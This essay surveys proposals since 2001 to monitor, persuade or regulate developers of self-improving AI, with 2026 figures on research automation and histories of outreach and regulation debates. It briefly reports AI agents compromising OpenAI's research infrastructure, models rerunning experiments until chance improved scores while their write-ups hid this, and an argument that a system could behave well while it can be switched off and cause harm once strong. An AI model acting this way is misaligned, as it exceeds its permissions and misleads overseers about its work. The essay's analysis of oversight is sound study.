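# Monitoring and persuading AI developers to hold back unsafe self-improving systems, and the precedents in other technologies

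## Self-improving AI and the groups that build it

Since about 2001, people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve itself have proposed that someone monitor the groups building it and persuade them not to do unsafe work. Some propose an envoy, a person or small body that would visit developers and argue for caution but could not compel them. Others want regulators, international inspectors, or states that threaten to sabotage a dangerous project. "Developer" here means any group that builds advanced AI, whether a company, a university team or a state programme. The dispute is mostly about whether persuasion and information can restrain developers that face no penalty for refusing.

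### The idea since 1965

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual task. Since designing machines is one of those tasks, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and machines would soon far surpass people. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most of the later argument is about that condition.

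Recursive self-improvement, the loop that would drive the explosion, means that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. A Chinese technology blogger, 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), uses an example in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* to distinguish this from ordinary improvement. A coding program that fixes more bugs than before has improved, but the improvement becomes recursive when the program rewrites its own tools and instructions so that its next round of rewriting also goes faster. An early design for such a program, Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine", could change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help, which is close to impossible in real engineering. Today's systems try the change, measure the result and keep what works. In July 2026 the start-up Weco reported that one AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step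 tasks by itself) had spent eight days rewriting another agent's code, and that the result beat a version human engineers had tuned for two years. Weco places this result at the lowest of its own levels of self-improvement.

Some organisations use the term only for the extreme case, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human help. *Technical primer* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses it this way, as does *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Nobody has yet built such a system, and Anthropic does not consider one inevitable.

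A loop of this kind may explode or slow down, depending on how long each generation takes to build. If the first new generation takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … never exceeds 24. If each generation takes a quarter longer than the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the loop slows down. Work that AI cannot do also limits the speedup. If people must still do a tenth of the research at their old pace, the whole cannot go more than ten times faster, however fast the AI is. Compute, the chips and processing used to train and run AI, may also run short. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025, and its report, *When AI Builds AI* (2026), records that experts disagreed about how far the automation would go.

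### Why a mistake might be permanent

Some people doubt that anyone could correct an unsafe system afterwards, and not all of their reasons require an intelligence explosion. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) begins with a slow case, in which a society hands more and more of its decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Each year the society would find these systems harder to replace, even if they stopped being obedient. If their number or ability jumped suddenly, people would not have those years in which they might notice the problem.

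Shulman and Armstrong, in a 2011 outline of a paper on AI arms races, argue that testing a weak AI system would reveal little about how it would behave once self-improvement had made it strong. More resources and better protection against interference are useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goals its makers would reject could behave well while it is weak and they can still switch it off, then do great harm once it is strong. Punishment might also come too late. Other states can punish a breach of a nuclear treaty after the event, but a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might by then be able to withstand their sanctions.

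Faster progress makes both problems worse. AISI warns that it could outpace efforts to measure what a model can do and to test safety measures for it. AISI also warns that as AI systems do more of the development work, each generation has more influence on the next. A flaw in one generation could then carry over to later ones.

All of this is a forecast, and people can still correct present systems. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the company shut down a service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. OpenAI could repair the problem after it happened because people still controlled the machines. The forecast is that people will not have that control over some later system, and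 no experiment on today's models can settle whether the forecast is right.

### Who the developers were, and who they are now

Between 2001 and 2012, anyone monitoring work on self-improving AI would have had a short list of little-known researchers and small groups to watch. Ben Goertzel led a group working on an AGI design called CogPrime. Bill Hibbard was writing about super-intelligent machines at the University of Wisconsin, and Schmidhuber was working in Switzerland. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a charity that feared the danger, at first hoped to build a safe system itself. DeepMind started in London in 2010 with the aim of building AGI. Most of these people published their ideas and many knew one another, so an envoy could probably have visited nearly all of them within a few months. Large companies received relatively little attention. When Shulman and Armstrong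 posted their outline on a blog, a reader asked whether they should also consider a corporate arms race, and suggested IBM as the candidate.

By late 2026 the list of leading developers is again short, but it now consists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few other very large companies, along with Chinese developers, some of which have money from state funds. University researchers are still involved. Foom, a magazine about AI, reported that academic and corporate researchers would hold the first formal workshop on recursive self-improvement at a leading AI conference in April 2026, and expected more than 500 people to attend.

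The change makes developers harder to persuade in one way and easier in another. A small team in 2005 had little to lose by waiting, but a company that automates its research first may gain a decisive advantage. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes that prospect as a major incentive to take humans out of the loop. An envoy therefore has to give such a company a reason to stop while its rivals carry on, but no longer has to convince it that a danger exists. OpenAI admits that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, and its *AI progress and recommendations* treats whether the field should slow down as it gets closer as an open question.

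### How far automation had got in 2026

OpenAI has made self-improvement a stated goal and set dates for it. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its target of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays, each of eight hours' running time, for every human workday. Before June the ratio was below one.

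A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists the post's main figures alongside comparable ones from Anthropic.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: delegated tasks of 2–4 human hours that agents finish unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) | The Rundown AI |
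| OpenAI: the same for tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) | The Rundown AI |
| Anthropic: share of AI research and development work that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | The Rundown AI |
| Anthropic: share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |

Part of the rise at OpenAI may come from researchers learning which jobs to delegate, since they choose the jobs and their choices changed over the year. Anthropic's 26% rests partly on ratings that Claude produced, and "leading" a task still means working under human supervision. Success rates also vary widely around the average. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs checking on training runs and failed at 75% of the complex coding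 jobs for inference, the running of finished models.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports contrary evidence from a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and correcting for that lowered the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear. Newer models that probably had the human technique in their training data still did not match it, so a lack of ideas cannot fully explain the results.

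*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) also criticizes benchmarks for mostly setting narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In each of its two case studies, agents tackled the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the unpublished papers' authors rejected both results.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Agents do well when somebody else has chosen a good question and a way to score the answer, but badly when they must supply those themselves. How much that matters depends on what drives progress in AI. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that its models now do well. METR, an independent evaluator that studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, provides some support for this. It estimated that the company's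 rate of improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Globaia's summary of the study, METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by assisting human researchers.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's work puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That seems too quick, because the agents' weakest skill, inventing something that works, would soon have to catch up with their strongest. But Owen and Bye themselves call progress exceptionally fast. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as not having reached DeepMind's own warning levels for automated AI research. FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at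 about 31%.

In August, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its newest model, because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Chip use on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% within a week. OpenAI reports that increased use on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so holding back one project mostly shifted chip use to others.

### Four activities that people run together

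Proposals to "oversee" developers usually mix several activities, which need different powers and can fail separately.

- Engagement is influencing developers by contact, argument, advice or help. When Foom asked the organisers of the self-improvement workshop why their plans gave safety so little mention, Mingchen Zhuge, the main contact, agreed that they could make the emphasis clearer, though the field was still at an early stage.
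- Monitoring is gathering information on what developers do, with or without their consent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is monitoring by consent, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
- Verification is checking whether a party keeps a specific promise or rule. Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold for automated research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
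- Enforcement is imposing a cost on a party that breaks a promise or rule. The UN Security Council did this in December 2006, when it put sanctions on Iran, which had broken its agreement with international nuclear inspectors and then refused to suspend uranium enrichment.

METR could observe and check, but unlike states, it had no power to punish AI companies. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, mentions that a US export-control directive was keeping Claude Fable 5 from the public in June 2026. Such an order counts as enforcement, rather than just compulsion, only if it responds to a breach.

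Two more terms describe reasons a developer might hold back. A threat is credible if the target believes it will be penalized for going ahead and not for stopping. A developer that expects a penalty either way has no reason to stop. Assurance is evidence that rivals are also holding back, which makes one's own restraint worthwhile. Without it, two companies that would each pause if the other did might both keep going, because neither can see what the other is doing. Shulman and Armstrong describe the underlying problem, which is that everyone bears the risk of an accident while the winner gets the benefits of being first.

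### The positions, and where they part

Supporters of persuasion think that an envoy who earns developers' trust can change what they do, because developers share the danger they create. Supporters of regulation want a law that binds every competitor at once, because competition keeps any one of them from holding back alone. Their opponents expect such a law to do more harm than good. Supporters of inspection want states to agree on limits and let inspectors check them, because national law does not bind developers in other countries. Supporters of deterrence doubt that rivals would keep such an agreement, and want states to threaten to sabotage any project that comes near an intelligence explosion. One person can hold more than one of these views. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for both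 a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

One open question is whether outsiders can see work on self-improving AI at all. Shulman and Armstrong expected AI to be much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons because it needs only skilled people and computers, with no rare materials to trace. Even access may not be enough, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

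Another question is whether people hold back when asked. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Foom that work on self-improvement was "unconscionable". The workshop's organisers agreed that nobody wants AI out of control, but defended their plans. OpenAI paused some of its training in July after an incident on its own systems, not at anyone's request.

The last question is whether restraint requires a threat. If developers continue only because they expect their rivals to, assurance that those rivals will stop could be enough without threats. But if a developer would go ahead even if every rival had stopped, assurance would only show it that it had no competition.

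## The case for persuading AI researchers

Supporters of persuasion think a self-improving AI that escaped human control would endanger its builders along with everyone else, unlike river pollution, where a company may profit while other people bear the harm. If so, a developer that presses on with an unsafe design is making a mistake, perhaps because it has never thought about the danger or wrongly believes its design is safe. Argument can correct such mistakes without a law, a treaty or a threat. It is much less useful with a developer that knows the danger but is racing its rivals.

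In the early years, many AI developers had probably not thought about the risks of self-improving systems. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took up AI safety, discussed these risks with a number of developers, and in May 2011 he described those talks to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript they both edited, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn says that AI developers "aren't necessarily aware of these issues".

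### What an envoy would do

Anyone trying to persuade AI researchers must first work out which groups matter, and that is easy to get wrong. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, an online discussion, one participant guessed that AI and related fields had about 10,000 researchers. Another replied that machine learning mostly had little to do with AGI, which would have made the list much shorter. But today's leading systems came out of machine learning, so anyone who relied on that reply would have approached the wrong people. Tallinn judged better when he told Karnofsky that he would watch neuroscientists and AGI start-ups, and that among large companies only Google might matter.

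The envoy next needs access. Developers hide their designs from competitors, so a visitor has to offer useful help and promise to keep secrets, which someone building a rival system can hardly do. After gaining access, the envoy would try to learn how the design works, whether the group intends it to improve itself, and who could order a halt.

The next argument is that an unsafe system would harm the people who switch it on. Tallinn's talk with Karnofsky suggests how making this argument might go. Karnofsky doubted that AI would suddenly surpass people, so Tallinn proposed that they spend a day or so going over all the evidence behind their estimates to see whether they could bring the numbers closer together. That approach suits a listener who is unsure of the facts, but it is less useful with one who worries about rivals. *Snowdenizing UFAI* quotes an exchange in which the philosopher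 David Chalmers discussed the danger with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would probably not block such AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

An envoy who can only ask people to stop has little to bargain with, so the role also includes suggesting safer lines of research. The envoy needs to stay in regular contact, because a project that is harmless this year may be dangerous in three years. Regular contact would also let the envoy carry warnings between groups. A reply to *Self-improving AGI* (2011), an essay in favour of keeping such work quiet, argued that a team working in secret is unlikely to warn others pursuing the same line of research if it finds that the research is dangerous.

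### The "evangelist" of 2001

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) contains perhaps the earliest proposal for someone to do this job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute and its only full-time worker, used "Friendly AI" for systems that go on benefiting people however capable they become. Most of the book explains how to design one, but in a short passage he hopes the institute will one day employ a "Friendship Evangelist" to help other AI projects make their systems safe. The evangelist would see all of the institute's safety research but take no part in building its AI, and so could sign any confidentiality agreement a project demanded. Yudkowsky could not sign such agreements because he expected to lead the institute's own AI work.

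The evangelist would help other projects go ahead safely, whereas an envoy might also ask them to wait. Yudkowsky opposed asking them to wait because he thought a campaign to stop AI would fail and would leave the lead to groups that cared less about safety.

The institute also published Guidelines on Friendly AI, based on the book's reasoning, as a standard for other projects to adopt. In the book, Yudkowsky says that a company that seriously believes its AI might one day surpass people should add each structural safety feature one stage of development before the system needs it. For example, before a program can resist changes to its goals, it should treat those goals as possibly mistaken and its programmers' corrections as evidence about the right ones. On the content of those goals, the company should do the tenth of the work that brings nine-tenths of the benefit. A non-profit project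 could do much more, and do it much earlier.

Yudkowsky kept these requests modest because researchers in a company may control little of its time and money. He also predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on safety as on the rest of its AI, so a careful project would fall only slightly behind a careless one. This prediction matters to the case for persuasion because developers are easy to persuade when safety takes little extra work. The prediction now looks doubtful, because OpenAI, with vastly more staff and money, admits it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

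Yudkowsky thought informal pressure was much better than formal rules. He did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also guarantee a safe AI. He thought a law requiring well-organised code would produce code that only looked well organised. In his view, people who understood the theory could judge a project more fully, using design features, test problems and performance measures as aids. Hibbard (2003) objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that this ignored the part politics must play in making AI safe.

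By then Yudkowsky had tried to do something like the evangelist's work with Ben Goertzel, whose company Webmind was building an AI. Goertzel expected a Friendly AI to grow more intelligent slowly, within an ordinary human economy. In an October 2000 email, Yudkowsky wrote that he hoped to convince him that the rise might be very rapid, or at least that he should design for that case. Yudkowsky then visited the company. Goertzel asked for a paper on how to make Webmind's existing design Friendly, and Yudkowsky wrote one, with diagrams, in about a week. Webmind immediately collapsed, as Yudkowsky complained in an April 2001 email headed *Making HAL Your Pal*, and he lost his test case. Goertzel had listened and asked for specific help, but nobody found out whether the company would have used the paper.

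Goertzel (2002), in *Novamente goal system*, explains that Yudkowsky had asked him to describe the goals of his next AI, Novamente. He had not managed that, but he added a short section on Friendly AI while editing his book about the system. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the idea of runaway AI progress, was harder to persuade. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, reports that whenever he suggested to Kurzweil that people might influence the outcome, he met "blank incomprehension". Goertzel disagreed, because he thought Kurzweil was trying to help people understand what was coming, partly in the hope of improving it.

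### A plan with names on it

In June 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, published a plan called *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*. He wanted to reach highly competent researchers whose work led towards AGI, and he named three: Josh Tenenbaum, who studied human and machine learning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and Henry Markram, who led a project in Switzerland to simulate the brain. The institute would talk to such researchers and give them introductory papers on the danger.

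The institute was also studying scientists who had given up dangerous work, or had turned to campaigning because of it, to learn what had changed their minds. Muehlhauser's examples were Joseph Rotblat, who left the atomic bomb project; Paul Berg, who joined a pause in genetic engineering; and Michael Michaud, who resigned from the search for extraterrestrial intelligence partly because he doubted that trying to make contact was safe. Such a study can suggest what persuaded these scientists, but to learn whether the same things usually persuade scientists, the institute would also have had to study those who heard similar warnings and carried on.

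*Publish AI Research Guidelines*, written by someone else at about this time, asks less of researchers. It assumes that they will change the direction of their work much more readily than they will abandon it. Some research might help with safety, some might help to build a safe AI, and some might be useful only for building an unsafe one, so the institute could publish recommendations that steer people away from the last kind. Whoever wrote them would have to understand every major branch of AI well enough to judge how it affects safety, and have a fair idea of what a safe design looks like. The author was unsure whether to name the most dangerous lines of research, because naming them would make the advice clearer but could also tell a reckless group where to look.

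### What a convinced researcher is worth

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* (2011), a forum post that grew out of an evening's discussion at a workshop, tries to put a price on persuasion. Suppose that one researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, will have the insight that makes AGI possible, and that humanity survives only if this researcher takes safety seriously. Let A be the chance that somebody creates such an AI, R the fraction of researchers whom a hundred good papers in the right journals would convince, and C the cost of one paper. Each dollar then reduces the risk by

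A × R / (100 × C)

The post puts A at 10%, R at 30% and C at $100,000, about the cost of a graduate student for a year. That gives 0.03 / 10,000,000, or three in a billion. With seven billion people alive, each dollar would save 21 lives on average. (The post gives a little over two, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) Its author found the result suspiciously good. The author thought the estimate would have to fall another thousandfold for persuasion to be an ordinary charity, but could not find a reason to reduce it that much.

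Readers questioned nearly every assumption. One pointed out that competition favours the reckless, so the winner would not be a random draw. Another doubted that people who take safety seriously would always succeed in building a safe system. Neither objection alone invalidates the estimate. If 30% of researchers are careful, but each is only half as likely as the others to finish first because care takes time, a careful one wins with probability 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. If half of the careful winners still build something unsafe, the figure falls to 9%. The remaining benefit is less than a third of the original, but still far more than a thousandth of it.

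Yudkowsky raised a stronger objection in the same discussion. He wrote that it is easy to look concerned, but a researcher clever enough to build AGI may not be clever enough to build a safe one, which might need a completely different design. At best, then, persuasion would lead this person to retire or join a safer project, and the next researcher would go ahead. Persuasion therefore only delays the work. If 30% of the field left, and progress depended only on how many people remained, work that would have taken ten years would take a little over fourteen, and the value of the delay would depend on what happened in those extra four years.

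Several people replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of persuasion. They argued that convinced researchers could work on the safety problem themselves, and that universities already had funding and many more clever people than the Singularity Institute would ever employ. The post's author explained that taking safety seriously would mean handing the project over to safety experts, not just adding a few precautions before switching the machine on. Recruiting safety researchers is the better argument for persuasion, since a new one is useful even if nobody else slows down. But it depends on somebody eventually solving the problem, and on the developers then using the solution.

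Wanting to stop may also be harder than the model implies. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes realising that he had to halt his own plans because he did not know how to build an AI safely. He writes that people in the AGI field lose status at once if they admit they are not ready to write code. Researchers with employees and investors would have more to lose than he did.

### When the employer disagrees

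Most researchers cannot halt a project, because their managers decide. *Snowdenizing UFAI* (short for "unfriendly AI"), written after Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, proposes that AI researchers sign a pledge to fight unsafe AGI inside their organisations, with outside allies, or by telling the public. The proposal relies less on leaks than on how the fear of them would affect a secret project. After Snowden, the agency began to require two people to be present when anyone opened certain sensitive files, and it probably turned away some good candidates. An AGI project that distrusted its own scientists would slow down in the same way, and if only a handful of people could do the work, losing a few of them would set the project back.

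Employers could use the pledge's list of signatories to screen out researchers. Several readers thought that governments would hire people who had not signed, leaving their projects with fewer people who cared about safety. One reader offered instead to support whistleblowers financially, which does not require anyone to identify themselves in advance. The author replied that the pledge need not be a formal document. The AGI community was still tiny, so its members might establish a shared norm before the field grew, and an employer could not easily screen out people for an opinion that nearly everyone held.

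Past experience suggests that managers would have little to fear from leaks. One reader estimated that five million Americans had high security clearances, and could think of only ten to twenty ethically motivated leaks in two decades, or at most one for every 250,000 people. A leak might also backfire, because a government whose secret project was exposed might speed it up and hide it better.

The readers also argued about how much danger a government would accept. One guessed that the managers of the wartime atomic bomb project would have carried on unless the chance of igniting the atmosphere had reached somewhere between 1% and 10%. Another found this alarming, since several governments might each accept a risk of that size. If ten projects each ran an independent 9% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 61%, though the second reader put it at 90%. The first reader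 did not think the decision would have rested on such a calculation. The administrators could not judge the physics, so they would probably have eventually accepted a report from the scientists that a test was too risky. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a developer's managers can second-guess its experts, as they often can in an AI company run by AI researchers.

### How the messenger looks

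Some objections concern the messengers. One reader of Muehlhauser's plan thought it could do more harm than any of the institute's other schemes, because it would teach experts to associate safety with cranks. Yudkowsky had written confidently about quantum mechanics, and this reader thought his arguments contained mistakes a specialist would notice. Experts who caught them would distrust whatever the institute wrote about AI, even if they already believed AI was dangerous.

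Another reader advised the institute to begin with the few AI researchers who already sympathised, since they could correct its arguments and explain how to persuade the rest. A sceptic answered that an organisation learns very little about its errors if it consults only people who half agree with it. A year earlier, Karnofsky had made the more demanding suggestion to Tallinn that the institute earn respect by making useful commercial products along the way, such as translation software. He argued that it should be able to do so if it really understood AI better than other people. Tallinn replied that this was like requiring a cure for a terminal disease to have some other use as well. This explains why the institute might not want to spend its time on products, but not why a busy AI developer should listen to people who have made none.

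The institute's hope of building its own AI also gave it a conflict of interest. One reader described its plan to alert other researchers as propaganda to make competitors slow down. Separating the evangelist from the institute's AI team, as Yudkowsky proposed, would have partly addressed this problem, but the institute would still have paid the evangelist's salary.

The way advocates approach researchers also matters. A researcher who hears at a first meeting that their work is hastening the end of the world will probably end the conversation, and will think they have already heard the next advocate's arguments, even if those are better. A friendlier advocate would start from what the researcher knows and cares about, and would keep blunt requests for people who already accept the danger. But an advocate who never risks giving offence may never ask for anything difficult. Persuasion can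 also backfire if only the most worried people leave a company, because colleagues who worry less will then do the work. This is a reason to ask some of the worried researchers to stay and change the company's plans from inside.

### Whether the advice would come too late

By 2013 Yudkowsky had little faith in visiting other people's projects. The Singularity Institute had by then become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he and Muehlhauser discussed its strategy with Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the published transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching an AGI project on the brink of disaster and giving it results that would make its system safe. He said the builders would have to have worked with safety in mind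 from the start.

His reason was that a single error in the part of a system that controls changes to its own code can permanently alter what the system is trying to do. Like Shulman and Armstrong, he did not think tests on a weaker version could rule this out. He was happy for a Friendly AI to use a vision program trained with standard statistical methods, as long as that program made no decisions about what to do. But he did not think anyone could add a safe architecture to a finished system made of such parts.

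Steinhardt saw a tradeoff between technical safety research and outreach. The more research people do, the later in a project developers can add safety. Building safety in from the start requires less research, but persuading developers to do so takes much more outreach. Amodei doubted that a system would be dangerous just because nobody could tell exactly how its vision worked, since a capable AI could learn the limits of its own components.

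If Yudkowsky was right, an envoy has to arrive before the group has settled on a design, when the danger still seems remote and the group has least reason to listen. A later visit can still work if Steinhardt was right, provided somebody has already done the research the envoy will bring. AI companies now do much of their safety training after they have built the basic model, which fits Steinhardt's view better. But people still direct the changes to those models, so Yudkowsky's harder case has not yet arisen.

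### What outreach had achieved by 2015

Before 2015 the documented results were small. Goertzel wrote his section on Friendly AI. During the argument over the marginal dollar, one reader claimed that academics took no interest in the danger. He or she withdrew the claim after another reader pointed to the coverage in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a leading textbook that Peter Norvig of Google co-wrote. In 2012 a reader of Muehlhauser's plan noticed that Wikipedia's article on general AI seemed not to mention risk, and someone else added a passage.

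Praise from developers is harder to interpret. Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, had urged a conference in Oxford to listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right!" That shows the message had reached Google. But one reader of Muehlhauser's plan reported that the head of Google's AGI team, apparently the same man, had said he was merely aware of the institute. Another reader asked whether he had done anything to make his team's work less dangerous.

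Legg, whom the plan named, is no better evidence for it. In 2011, a year before Muehlhauser's post, he had told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Talks with safety advocates may have helped form that view, but he went on building DeepMind while he held it. Meanwhile, MIRI was moving away from persuasion. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said it was gathering people to do research, and only secondarily people who might influence others. Muehlhauser had found that academics were also far more interested in technical research than in writing about strategy. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a long study of the institute's choices, still listed as an open question how safety researchers should deal with governments and corporations.

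The largest success came in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, brought AI researchers from companies and universities to Puerto Rico to meet people worried about the long-term danger. An open letter from the meeting called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and an accompanying paper suggested topics, including how to check that a system meets its specification and how to keep control of one that does not. DeepMind's three founders signed the letter, as did Norvig. Elon Musk gave $10 million for the research.

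This was close to what *Publish AI Research Guidelines* had proposed, but it had more prestigious backers and no list of dangerous work to avoid. The letter contained no request to stop or slow down, which must have made it easier to sign. The signatures and the money show that outreach had made the subject respectable and moved some people into safety research, but they are not evidence that any developer gave up or delayed a project.

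### Whether outreach helped to start the race

Critics argue that warnings about AI's dangers did harm. To convince people that AI could be dangerous, safety advocates first had to convince them that it could be enormously powerful and might arrive soon. Some listeners may have taken that as a reason to build it.

The history of the companies offers some support for this. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. There they met the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Thiel also gave money to the institute, and one of its documents from February 2011 mentions $250,000 from him. Tallinn valued the Summit as a place to spread ideas about safety, but it evidently spread interest in AGI too. He also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round. Musk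 co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, eleven months after the Puerto Rico meeting.

The most direct testimony comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman knew about OpenAI more directly than about DeepMind, and he may also have enjoyed teasing a prominent critic.

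Amodei's case shows that a record of contact is weak evidence of persuasion. He took part in the conversations of 2011 and 2013, and later helped found a company that says it exists to make AI safe. But he argued with the institute both times. In 2011 he told Tallinn that the idea of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was so vague that it probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. The conversations may still have influenced him, but the transcripts don't show whether they did.

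The meetings, the investments and Altman's statement are on record, but the claim that the companies would not exist without the outreach is conjecture. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind years before DeepMind began, and he did not need Thiel to interest him in AGI. The rapid progress of neural networks after 2012 would have attracted money to the field in any case. Outreach seems more likely to have affected who founded the leading companies, and perhaps how early, than whether anyone did.

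If that is right, the harm came mostly from publicity that reached investors and founders who had not yet joined the field. Talking privately to people already building AGI carries less of that risk, because they already know about the idea. Tallinn talked to such people, but he also financed some of them. Investing in a company gives better access than visiting it, but it also gives the company money to go faster.

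## The case for government regulation, and the case against it

An envoy might persuade researchers, but researchers do not always decide what their employers build. Hibbard made this his main argument for regulation in May 2003, when he and Yudkowsky debated regulation on two email lists. He wanted a government agency to monitor AI development and enforce safety rules, and he thought only a broad public movement could lead to such an agency.

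### The dispute of 2003

*Creating Friendly AI* had argued the opposite two years earlier. Yudkowsky expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to handle safety well. A review board would help only if it was more competent than at least one leading project, and it would then also impose its ideas on the projects that were more competent than it. He thought Congress would do worse, and expected any rules it produced to be "completely unworkable". Most people pictured AI as a servant that longs to rebel, so legislators would demand something like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, fixed so that the machine could not override them. They might also see the features that would let an AI correct mistakes in its goals as loopholes.

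Hibbard replied that the breakthroughs would indeed come from individual researchers, many of them well-meaning, but that rich organisations would get hold of the ideas by reading them, buying them or hiring their inventors. A government might seize them. He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, and that the owners would choose the AIs' goals. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. He had in mind rules like those that stop companies from selling dangerous cars or polluting rivers.

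The next day Yudkowsky (2003) replied in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (SIAI was the Singularity Institute) that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could make those values fair to everybody, while anyone who didn't would lose control of it, whatever they told it to do. He therefore saw no conflict of interest for voters to settle. He also said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to have written them.

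Part of this reply is weak, because an owner who could build a fair AI might still prefer a selfish one. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone who had mastered the art would use it for something so "small and mean". That is a judgment about researchers' characters, but Hibbard's point was that their employers would decide which kind to build.

In reply, Hibbard (2003) compared AI to nuclear power. Government workers regulate the design and operation of reactors, and Americans who doubted that reactors were safe had stopped the building of new ones through ordinary politics. He also wanted the people who train young AIs to be screened like those who control major weapons. But reactor inspectors can use a theory to judge when a reactor is safe, and Yudkowsky complained that nobody had such a theory for AI.

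In a longer message on 26 May, Hibbard dealt with this by putting the burden of proof on designers, so that regulators would not have to work out for themselves whether a design was safe. He thought that if some clever designers refused to cooperate, others just as clever would agree to. This is probably his best idea, since it stops a project from going ahead while its safety is unknown. But if nobody can show that any design is safe, the rule becomes a ban until somebody solves the problem, a consequence he did not discuss. Hibbard thought a ban on AI was technically impossible and politically unlikely.

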